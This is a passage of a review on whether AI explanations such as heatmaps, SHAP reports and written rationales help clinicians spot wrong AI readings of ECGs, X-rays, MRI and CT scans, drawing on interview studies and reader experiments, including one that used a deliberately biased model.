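Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, studied heatmaps for an AI model that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors can't do themselves. They adapted an existing network to the task, and it was right on 74% of the test ECGs. They then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps and interviewed two practising physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology. The physicians examined the heatmaps separately, without knowing the patients' sex, and then agreed on a joint view.

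Neither clinician could find a feature of the trace that the colour consistently marked. They expected it to fall on the same part of each QRS complex, since every heartbeat repeats the same sequence, but it mostly didn't. This was surprising because Hicks and colleagues had used the same method on the same task and found that it highlighted the downslope of the R wave. Storås and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because their network read ten seconds of ECG at once, which may have spread the colour over many beats. They recommend training on median beats instead.

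The heatmaps' low resolution was also a problem. The network's last convolutional layer had only five units. If these divided the ten-second recording evenly, each covered two seconds, or two to three heartbeats at a normal heart rate. The researchers used the layer before it to get a finer heatmap, but this may still have been too coarse to separate one part of a QRS complex from another.

Of the 919 heatmaps that the researchers analysed, 93.3% of those for women were dark blue, meaning that almost nothing seemed important, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians guessed that the network had learned what a male ECG looks like and classified everything else as female. Grad-CAM would hide this kind of reasoning, because it may have nothing to colour when a classification depends on the absence of a feature. A model that classifies an ECG as normal because it has found no abnormality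 could produce the same empty heatmap for a healthy patient and for one whose infarction it has missed.

After looking at the heatmaps, the physicians had less confidence in the network, even though the researchers had made heatmaps only for ECGs that it classified correctly. For close inspection, the researchers picked 15 of those on which the network was most certain. Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method rather than the network, and conclude that heatmaps like these aren't useful in the clinic. Two physicians are too few to settle that, but their difficulty was basic enough that others would probably share it.

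The physicians also asked for the predicted probabilities and the mix of patients in the data. A probability would at least separate the network's high-confidence predictions from its low-confidence ones, and a doctor can use it without knowing what a female ECG looks like.

A patient's age poses a further difficulty, because errors in estimating it can be informative. Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, used data from more than 1.5 million patients in Brazil to build a network that estimates age from the ECG. Its average error was 8.4 years. Patients whose estimated age was more than eight years above their real age died at a 79% higher rate than those with a close estimate, after adjustment for age and sex. The association was weaker but still present in patients with normal ECGs.

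When a model estimates a patient's age from an ECG, knowing the real age isn't enough for a doctor to tell whether the model is wrong, because it is meant to report large gaps between the two. If it estimates 70 for a patient of 55, the doctor can't tell from the trace whether the gap reflects signs of disease or an error.

The signs the network uses to estimate a patient's age are too subtle to see. Lima and colleagues compared standard measurements on normal ECGs between patients whose age the network greatly overestimated and those whose age it greatly underestimated. The median QRS complex lasted 92 milliseconds in the first group and 90 in the second, a difference of a twentieth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. When the researchers had three doctors compare pairs of ECGs and say which one the network had given the higher age, the doctors couldn't tell, even with feedback.

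Heatmaps for such predictions still have some use. A heatmap that is brightest over electrical noise would be suspicious whatever the model was predicting, and the physicians in the study by Storås and colleagues wondered whether poor recordings had misled the network. Otherwise, a heatmap may do little more than change the doctor's trust. Messy heatmaps lowered trust in correct predictions, and tidy ones might raise trust in wrong ones.

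### Written reports from SHAP values

Clinicians might find an explanation more useful if it named the ECG feature involved. Arends and colleagues propose a scale for explanations, from level 0 (a bare prediction) to level 5 (reasoning like an expert's). A heatmap over the P wave is at level 1 because it only shows a location. "ST-segment elevation in V2" is at level 3 because it names the feature in clinical terms.

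Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, aim for something like level 3 with a system that detects abnormal heartbeats from wearable monitors. Its decision trees use 40 measurements of the signal. The explanations come from SHAP, which the Kyoto experiment also used. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. If the model gives an average beat a 10% chance of being abnormal and this one 70%, SHAP might split the 60-point difference into +45 for the beat's early arrival, +25 for its width and −10 for its normal height. A language model then turns these numbers into a short report.

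When Khalid and colleagues surveyed 12 practising cardiologists, 11 (91.7%) agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 91.7% runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Khalid and colleagues write in their introduction that the survey demonstrates that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence", but they also describe it as formative feedback and not as clinical validation. The second description is better, because the cardiologists were judging an effect on themselves, and more trust is an improvement only if they place it in the right predictions.

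Written reports also add a step where errors can occur. Some of the 40 measurements have an obvious clinical meaning, but others are statistics or wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe how the signal varies at different time scales) with no everyday name. The language model has to translate these into terms a cardiologist recognises. The cardiologist would struggle to notice a bad translation, because it would still read like a sensible remark about the ECG.

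The same system has a separate module that may do more to warn of some errors. The module estimates the probability that someone has tampered with the signal, and the system marks the reading as untrusted when that probability is too high. This covers only one cause of wrong readings, but the cardiologist doesn't have to spot the problem from an explanation.

### Accuracy or explanation?

Clinicians often say they would accept AI readings without explanations if the readings were accurate. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians, including cardiologists, emergency doctors, anaesthetists and general practitioners. Most distrusted the diagnoses that ECG machines print today, and some had learned early in their training to ignore them.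 They expected future AI to be better, and most didn't mind how it reached its conclusions as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted "to know less" because staff already have too much to deal with.

However, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues set a high bar in their question by defining explainability as being able to fully comprehend every step by which an algorithm produces its output. No heatmap meets that standard, but the clinicians did like visual aids. The interviewers showed them traces with the QT interval coloured from cool (normal) to warm (prolonged). Fixed rules determined the colours, so the doubts about Grad-CAM's faithfulness don't apply to these displays.

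Two of the clinicians described opposite effects that an explanation could have on someone facing a wrong reading. A junior doctor recalled being terrified by a printout with "STEMI" at the top, saying "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". Marks on particular leads might have helped the doctor either find the elevation there or gain a reason to doubt the machine. A trainee anaesthetist said that when part of the trace is highlighted, it "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This describes the white-box paradox, though Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues cite the comment as a point in favour of visualisations.

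A consultant anaesthetist worried that if the system drew attention to one thing, "you'd be necessarily neglecting another area". Several physicians in Würzburg made a similar complaint after using marked ECGs.

Physicians in another interview study, *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, disagreed about whether AI needs to be transparent. Some considered transparency essential and compared opaque algorithms to oracles. Others thought full transparency might be neither feasible nor necessary, and pointed to troponin, a blood test for heart muscle damage. Doctors rely on troponin because they know how often it is wrong and in which patients, and when a result looks odd, they repeat the test or weigh it against the symptoms. On this view, good data on the model's errors protects best against wrong AI readings, and explanations are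 optional.

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, found that explanations may matter more than clinicians say. In the study, 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 scenarios about clinical AI in general, which varied in eight ways. Explainability had a large effect on trust (coefficient 0.63), similar to the effects of a familiar interface (0.71) and team agreement (0.64). The coefficient for stated accuracy was only 0.10.

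The effect of accuracy depends on how much it varied between scenarios, since a rise from 60% to 96% should change trust far more than a rise from 94% to 96%. Ríos-Díaz also reports that five features of how the AI works and fits into the team, including explainability, accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, against 19.7% for three features related to outcomes. If all eight had mattered equally, the split would have been 62.5% to 37.5%, so the imbalance partly reflects the number of features in each group.

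The participants were also rating scenarios, with no patient's ECG to check an explanation against. Their trust seems to have risen because the system was explainable, regardless of how good its explanations would have been. If doctors behave the same way at work, a useless heatmap could raise trust about as much as a useful one.

A smaller study from Navarra, in northern Spain, suggests the opposite. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust or distrust AI, though they consistently asked for explanations. The methods may account for the difference, because varying the scenarios can reveal influences that people don't notice or wouldn't admit to when ranking their reasons directly. A doctor can sincerely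 believe that accuracy matters most and still be swayed by a heatmap, especially as the heatmap is on the screen every time and the model's accuracy on local patients is often unknown.

In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a survey of 756 staff, 64% of cardiologists expressed confidence in AI, rising to 84% if it were explainable. Only 7.8% of all respondents had any formal training in AI, so few are likely to know that a heatmap can look right while the model is wrong. Explanations alone wouldn't persuade everyone to use AI, as 60% said their adoption depended on endorsement in clinical guidelines.

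### Explained ECG models in routine care

None of these studies observed clinicians using an explained AI-ECG model on their own patients. *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* describes a tool for follow-up after catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation. Its developers asked cardiologists to imagine using it in their daily routine. The cardiologists welcomed the explanations, but one said they "don't have that much time to look at ECGs and scores in detail". Someone who wants the tool to save time is unlikely to spend that time checking its explanations. The developers warn that some of the cardiologists' expectations may prove false.

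The most ambitious plan to test explanations in routine work came from Portal Telemedicina, a digital healthcare organisation in Brazil. Technicians in its clinics record ECGs and send them to physicians elsewhere. About 7.5% of exams are too poor to read, and by the time a physician notices, the patient may have gone home to a remote area. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that flags poor recordings while the patient is still there, with a Grad-CAM heatmap meant to show the technician what is wrong.

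The researchers first interviewed two executives, three developers and four technicians from the organisation. All nine found heatmaps useful, and almost all thought they were the best kind of explanation for technicians. Some also worried about over-reliance. One had already seen it among doctors, some of whom think the AI will do better than they would, so "they leave the work to the AI".

The planned study would have followed six clinics under three conditions: no AI, flags alone, and flags with heatmaps. Each clinic would have worked under two conditions, switching halfway. For each flag, the technician would have pressed a button to accept or overrule it, and separately recorded whether they repeated the exam. Physicians would have judged which recordings were really unreadable.

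This design could have measured error detection directly, because the network makes many mistakes. On a realistic mix of exams, 68% of its flags were right, and it caught 42% of the poor recordings. In 1,000 exams, it would correctly flag about 32 of the 75 poor ones and wrongly flag about 15 good ones. If the technicians overruled more of the wrong flags with a heatmap than without one, but no more of the right ones, the heatmaps would be helping them catch errors.

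Detecting a 10-point difference would require about 390 wrong flags, or about 26,000 exams, in each condition. A telemedicine network might manage this during ordinary work, but a laboratory study could not. Only two of the six clinics would switch between flags alone and flags with heatmaps, so most of the comparison would be between clinics with different staff and patients. The 43 missed recordings would have no flag and therefore no heatmap.

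The results would also apply only partly to diagnosis. Technicians can often see for themselves that a trace is noisy or an electrode has come loose, and accepting a wrong flag leads to a repeated exam, not an unnecessary procedure. Like the registered Grad-CAM trial, the plan also counts high agreement with the AI as a sign of trust, whether the flags are right or wrong.

Lucic and colleagues presented the plan at a workshop as work in progress and believed it would be the first study to follow how explanations affect end users over time. They do not appear to have published results.

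## Radiology experiments with heatmaps and marked images

Nobody has yet published an ECG experiment that compares heatmaps with advice alone on readings the model got wrong, but radiology researchers have run several such comparisons on X-rays and scans. Radiology should be where heatmaps are most likely to help, because a tumour or a patch of pneumonia sits in one place that can be highlighted, whereas an ECG abnormality is often a matter of timing or of something missing.

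### A model with a planted bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians a deliberately unreliable AI model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (lungs that can't supply the blood with enough oxygen). Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

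Each clinician read two cases without AI as a baseline, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. One of the biases made the model report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap over the X-ray with every prediction, while the other 231 saw the predictions without heatmaps.

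| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps did not offset the effect of the biased model. The bias lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, and those who saw heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points (interval −2.7 to +7.2), which could easily be due to chance. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

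The result doesn't support the white-box paradox either. If the heatmaps had only made predictions more convincing, clinicians should have done worse with them when the model was biased, but they did slightly better. The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Judging by the width of the interval, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points in the biased cases, which makes it far more sensitive than the planned Grad-CAM trial on ECGs is likely to be.

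The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The first two conditions for catching an error from a heatmap therefore held reasonably well, since the colour reflected something the model used and looked different when the model was going wrong. The failure came when clinicians had to interpret the colour, because colour over a rib or a collarbone doesn't show that the model has estimated the patient's age from the skeleton. To work that out, a clinician has to know that networks take such shortcuts and then guess which one this model took.

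A planted bias is also a systematic error that people could in principle learn to recognise. But three biased cases are very few to learn from, and a hospital doctor who used the same model for a year might do better than these clinicians.

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard one. With a mixture of the two, clinicians would therefore do worse than with no AI if more than about 20% of cases triggered the bias (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33% (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1)). This is the most favourable reading of the heatmaps in this experiment, and it depends on two differences (4.4 versus 2.9, and 9.1 versus 11.3) that are each compatible with zero.

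Jabbour and colleagues split their results by model. This only approximates splitting them by whether the advice was right, because a standard model also makes mistakes. The participants were not radiologists, and many would probably have relied on a radiologist's report in ordinary work.

### Marks on advice that is always right

Doctors followed wrong advice on X-rays even when it came without marks. In 2021 the psychologist Susanne Gaube and her colleagues asked 265 physicians to review chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. The physicians were about equally accurate under both labels, although the radiologists among them rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. A post about the study, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, reports that the physicians could not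 effectively filter out the inaccurate advice.

The follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), tested marks on the image. Radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the condition was visible. As in the Würzburg ECG experiments, all the advice was correct. The analysis excluded two X-rays, one because the patient was healthy and there was nothing to mark, and one because of a technical fault.

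Physicians who weren't radiologists were 5.66 percentage points more accurate when the X-rays were marked (p = 0.042), which is about one extra correct diagnosis for every three physicians reading six X-rays each. Radiologists were 3.41 points more accurate, which could be chance (p = 0.120). They had less room to improve, and the marks also seemed to help them a lot on the one very hard X-ray.

The researchers also varied whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. In their statistical model, marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as human. The model includes a term for marks and label together, so the estimate for advice labelled as AI is 2.30 × 0.57, or about 1.3. The difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.139), but the better-known 2.30 overstates what the experiment found for advice labelled as AI.

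Non-radiologists rated advice that came with a marked image 0.24 points higher on a seven-point quality scale, though the diagnosis and findings were the same. Their confidence in their own answers barely changed. This surprised Gaube and her colleagues, who had expected the marks to make physicians surer about accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. If the marks had mainly helped physicians verify the advice, some of them would probably have felt more certain afterwards. Perhaps the marks just made the advice look more thorough.

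This experiment included no wrong advice, so it measured only under-reliance. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the non-radiologists' gain would disappear if the same marks lowered their accuracy on wrong advice by about 23 points (5.66 × 0.8 / 0.2). That drop is larger than any effect of explanations in the experiments that did include wrong advice. So marks could well help these physicians overall, even if they made AI errors somewhat harder to catch.

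### Marked regions against similar cases

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, did include wrong advice. They simulated an AI that gave advice on chest X-rays, and varied whether the advice was right and how confident the AI appeared. They also compared two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marks the part of the image that supports the diagnosis, while a global explanation shows an example image of the same condition for comparison. The 220 physicians, again a mix of radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine, each saw only one kind.

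When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with global explanations. This difference was clearly significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the advice was wrong, physicians with local explanations were correct slightly less often than those with global explanations (23.6% vs. 26.1%).

One would expect this pattern if a mark on the image is more persuasive than an example from another patient. Physicians also showed more of what Prinster and colleagues call simple trust with local explanations. They were quicker to agree with the AI and slower to depart from it, whether or not its advice was right. They did not report finding either kind of explanation more useful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

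The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can only compare local explanations with global ones. It can't show whether local explanations help when the AI is right, whether they do harm when it is wrong, or whether global explanations get in the way. Which of the two is better depends on how often the model errs. Local explanations scored 7.5 points higher than global explanations did when the advice was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong, so they are the better choice unless the AI is wrong in at least three cases out of four.

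When a mark leads a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis, the marked abnormality may still be real, which is a different problem from a network relying on noise. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps and found that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with an incorrect AI.

### Three wrong brain tumours

A Canadian experiment on glioma, a type of brain tumour, used the errors of a real model. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to decide from MRI whether each of 25 tumours was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each patient, the surgeons gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heatmap. Their average accuracy was 82.5%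 unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The model alone scored 88.0%.

These averages hide what happened when the network was wrong. Jin and colleagues published a diagram that counts every decision by whether the surgeon and the AI were right, and the two cases can be separated from it:

| Stage | Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) |
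|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 576 (86.0%) | 50 (56.2%) |
| After the prediction | 612 (91.3%) | 42 (47.2%) |
| After the heatmap | 616 (91.9%) | 43 (48.3%) |

The prediction helped in 36 decisions and did harm in eight. The heatmap had almost no effect, as only 13 of the 759 decisions changed after it appeared. Each change can be classified from the published totals. In six, a surgeon who had wrongly rejected the AI's answer accepted it. In three, a surgeon who had agreed with a wrong prediction switched to the right answer, which is the effect developers hope heatmaps will have. In two, a surgeon gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and in the last two, a surgeon abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given.

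After the prediction, surgeon and AI were both wrong in 47 decisions. The heatmap led surgeons to catch three of these errors (6%) but also to make two new ones of the same kind, a net gain of one.

The 89 decisions are also weaker evidence than they appear because they concern only three patients. Jin and colleagues question one patient's reference diagnosis, a tumour recorded as low-grade that the network classified as a glioblastoma. If the network was right, some of the surgeons counted as misled were correct.

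The surgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.12. The heatmap for the disputed tumour scored 6.65, although the prediction counted as wrong, while one for a correctly classified low-grade tumour scored 3.13. Jin and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate plausible and implausible heatmaps, so they don't show how often wrong predictions come with plausible heatmaps. But the set had only three wrong predictions, so the heatmap was rated above average in at least a third of the cases where surgeons could have caught an error.

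An unusually poor heatmap method doesn't explain the result either. The researchers compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it represented their network most faithfully, though it had mixed results in the Utrecht tests on ECGs. The surgeons complained that the colour marked a location without giving a reason. One tried to work out whether a highlighted area was dead tissue at the tumour's core, noticed that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour, and gave up, saying "I don't know, it's just confusing."

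Before showing each heatmap, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never did. They were much more likely to want it when the AI had disagreed with them. That is sensible, but in 39 of the 89 decisions with wrong advice, the surgeon had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer. The AI's answer had just confirmed their view, so these surgeons had the least reason to look at an explanation. If a hospital system showed heatmaps only on request, most of them would presumably never have seen one.

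The surgeons' trust in the network rose from 5.31 to 6.72 out of 10 when they saw how it had performed on test scans, but did not rise further (6.62) after they had used it with heatmaps on all 25 patients.

As in the Siena ECG study, the readers had already answered before they saw the explanation, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons may have been reluctant to change their answers again. Even so, the study is among the better ones available. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated it as one of only eight studies, 15.7% of those assessed, with a low risk of bias.

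### When heatmaps make some readers worse

The neurosurgeons hardly reacted to the heatmaps, but other readers have reacted a good deal, and not always to their benefit. Alongside their ECG experiment, Cabitza and colleagues had 12 Italian radiologists assess 240 knee MRI exams for abnormalities with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of them. The radiologists answered before seeing the advice for half of the exams and saw it from the start for the other half. In each half, 60 exams came with a Grad-CAM heatmap and 60 without.

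When the radiologists made their own reading before seeing the AI's advice, they were less accurate with heatmaps than without them. Cabitza and colleagues call this a case of the white-box paradox and describe the effect of explanations across their two experiments as null or detrimental. Accuracy was higher when the advice was shown from the start, as it was for ECGs.

But overall accuracy can also fall for other reasons. For example, a radiologist who sees an odd heatmap next to a correct diagnosis may reject the diagnosis. Telling these causes apart would require the accuracy on the 20% of exams with wrong advice. If the AI's errors were spread evenly, each radiologist read 12 of these exams in each combination of order and heatmap. That gives 144 readings per combination, enough to detect a difference of about 17 percentage points.

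It is also unclear what model the heatmaps came from. Grad-CAM needs a neural network, but the researchers describe the AI as simulated. If they set the advice in advance, as they did for the ECGs, the heatmaps could not have exposed a model's error. The 60 exams with heatmaps could also have been a little harder than the 60 without, which may have affected the comparison.

An ultrasound experiment from Oxford shows the differences between individual readers most clearly. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was new to them. The ten participants assessed 65 images alone, again at least a day later with an AI model's estimate, and a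 third time with an explanation as well.

The explanation was more elaborate than an ordinary heatmap. The network compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images, and the display highlights both and gives the age of the fetus in the training image. A clinician reasons similarly when they think a fetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like one they have seen at 30 weeks.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test that treats the two stages as separate groups of people, which discards information. A paired test on the changes they list for each of the ten readers is also not significant (p ≈ 0.35), with an interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

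The ten readers' changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Six readers improved, one of them by only 0.2 days, and four got worse. Nothing the researchers knew about the readers beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit.

How closely readers followed the model's estimates seems to explain much of the change in their error, at least at the extremes. One reader agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% after, and this reader's error fell by 7.1 days. Another reader's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days. That reader wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's average error was 9.4 days, far below a typical reader's, so readers improved if the explanations drew them closer to its estimates and got worse if the explanations put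 them off. Both changes could happen without the explanations helping either reader tell which estimates were wrong.

Age estimates can be off by any amount, so Nicolson and colleagues judged reliance by whether the model's estimate or the reader's first estimate was closer to the true age. If the model was closer, moving towards its estimate counted as appropriate reliance and not moving counted as under-reliance. If the model was further away, moving towards its estimate counted as over-reliance. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

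The definition ignores the size of the errors, so a reader who moves towards a model that is one day worse counts the same as one who moves towards a model that is six weeks worse. It does improve on a split into right and wrong predictions by taking into account whether the reader should have followed the model. A model that is wrong by ten days can still help a reader who is wrong by thirty.

Explanations slightly raised the readers' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but not their trust in the model. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, which was close to significant (p = 0.084). Several readers complained that the highlighted parts had nothing to do with the image. By the end of the study, readers were also less comfortable with using such a tool at work (3.50 out of 5, down from 4.30).

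Readers who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). This is encouraging because other studies have found that clinicians' opinions of explanations poorly predict how much the explanations influence them. But the study had only ten readers, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

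The experiment with the most readings appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Yesil (2026) reported on it in October in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The experiment's design and numbers match those in a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including medical trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each read the scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The advice was right on 80% of the scans.

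Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). With that advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. The comparison with no AI combines the effects of the prediction and the marks. Gaube and colleagues report that the marks themselves reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the more difficult scans with bleeding. Readers, especially novices, also found marked advice more useful.

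The main finding was that readers lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on ten, which gave each reader four times as many chances to ignore correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Readers who rejected the right answer on 10% of the 40 scans would have to accept the wrong one on 40% of the other ten to lose the same amount. The finding may well hold in practice, since a hospital wouldn't buy an AI that was wrong half the time. But we can infer little from it about how likely readers are to accept a wrong prediction when they see one.

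*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports similar results. In simulations, over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Several of these settings were apparently ones that Cabitza's group had studied before. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on average, and ignoring the AI was the more common and more serious failure.

The key result for error detection is how the 125 readers did, with and without marks, on the ten scans with wrong advice. This experiment should measure that better than any other, because it produced about 1,250 such readings in each condition, enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 percentage points if readers' decisions were independent. Gaube and colleagues say in their abstract that annotations reduced under-reliance, but they make no such claim for over-reliance. They also conclude that hospitals need countermeasures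 beyond current explanation methods, which suggests that the marks did not help readers catch the AI's errors.

The marks also could not have helped much with any bleeds the AI missed, because it would not have marked them. An ECG model that misses an infarction would likewise have nothing to mark.

### Results by whether the AI was right

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in these experiments much more than explanations raised or lowered it. The neurosurgeons' accuracy fell by 9 points with wrong advice, and the heatmap recovered 1 of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% with wrong advice in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. That study used no explanations, but the fall left a lot of room for them to help. The sizes of these falls can't be compared between studies because a mammogram can go into several categories,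 while the glioma question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

Unless the table states otherwise, the last two columns compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained.

| Study | Readers | Explanation | Wrong advice included? | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap on X-ray | Yes, from a biased model | +1.5 points (standard model) | +2.3 points, not significant (biased model) |
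| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | Radiologists and other physicians | Mark on X-ray | No | +5.7 points for non-radiologists; +3.4 for radiologists, not significant | Not tested |
| Prinster and colleagues, chest X-rays | 220 physicians | Marked region or example image | Yes | 92.8% with marked region, 85.3% with example image | 23.6% with marked region, 26.1% with example image |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee MRI | 12 radiologists | Grad-CAM heatmap | Yes, 20% of exams | Not separated; lower accuracy overall in the human-first order | Not separated |
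| Jin and colleagues, glioma | 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad heatmap | Yes, 3 of 25 patients | +0.6 points | +1.1 points (one decision) |
| Nicolson and colleagues, fetal age | 10 ultrasound clinicians | Highlighted parts of similar images | Yes, errors of varying size | Not separated; average error 1.4 days smaller, not significant | Not separated |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain CT | 125 radiologists and novices | Marks on scan | Yes, 20% of scans | Less under-reliance | No improvement reported in the abstract |

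## Radiology experiments with written explanations

A written explanation names a finding and connects it to the diagnosis, whereas a heatmap only marks a place on the image. For example, an explanation might describe a white patch at the base of the left lung as a sign of pneumonia. Doctors may accept a wrong diagnosis more readily when they are given that connection than when they have to make it themselves.

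The style of an explanation may also persuade clinicians. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 X-rays. They then used a language model to rewrite 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, and trained their X-ray model on the results. A model trained this way will probably sound like a radiologist even when its diagnosis is wrong.

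Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, suggest that fluent text gives non-experts an illusion of understanding, and that naming a feature can lead people to reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit. A junior doctor who reads "slight ST elevation in lead V3" may well start to see it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

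### Text, a heatmap or both

The experiment in *Fool Me Once?*, by Maxime Kayser and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, comes close to such a test. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a written explanation, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and advice with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different model, although the same network produced all the advice.

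For each X-ray, the network suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Participants could correctly reject a wrong suggestion without knowing what the patient had, so the experiment measures error detection more directly than most.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap alone. Participants with text alone agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

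If text explanations raised agreement by 3.5 points and left overall accuracy unchanged, half of the extra agreement must have been with right advice and half with wrong advice. Because 70% of the advice was right, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points when the advice was right (1.75 / 0.7) and fall by 5.8 points when it was wrong (1.75 / 0.3), so participants would catch fewer errors.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations led to over-reliance. The evidence that text did worse than heatmaps is firmer than the evidence that it did worse than no explanation. Across all the wrong advice, they report no significant drop with text compared with advice alone, and the calculation above implies a gap of only about 4 points. The gap was clear for one kind of wrong advice, which they identified by judging the explanations separately from the advice.

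### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis
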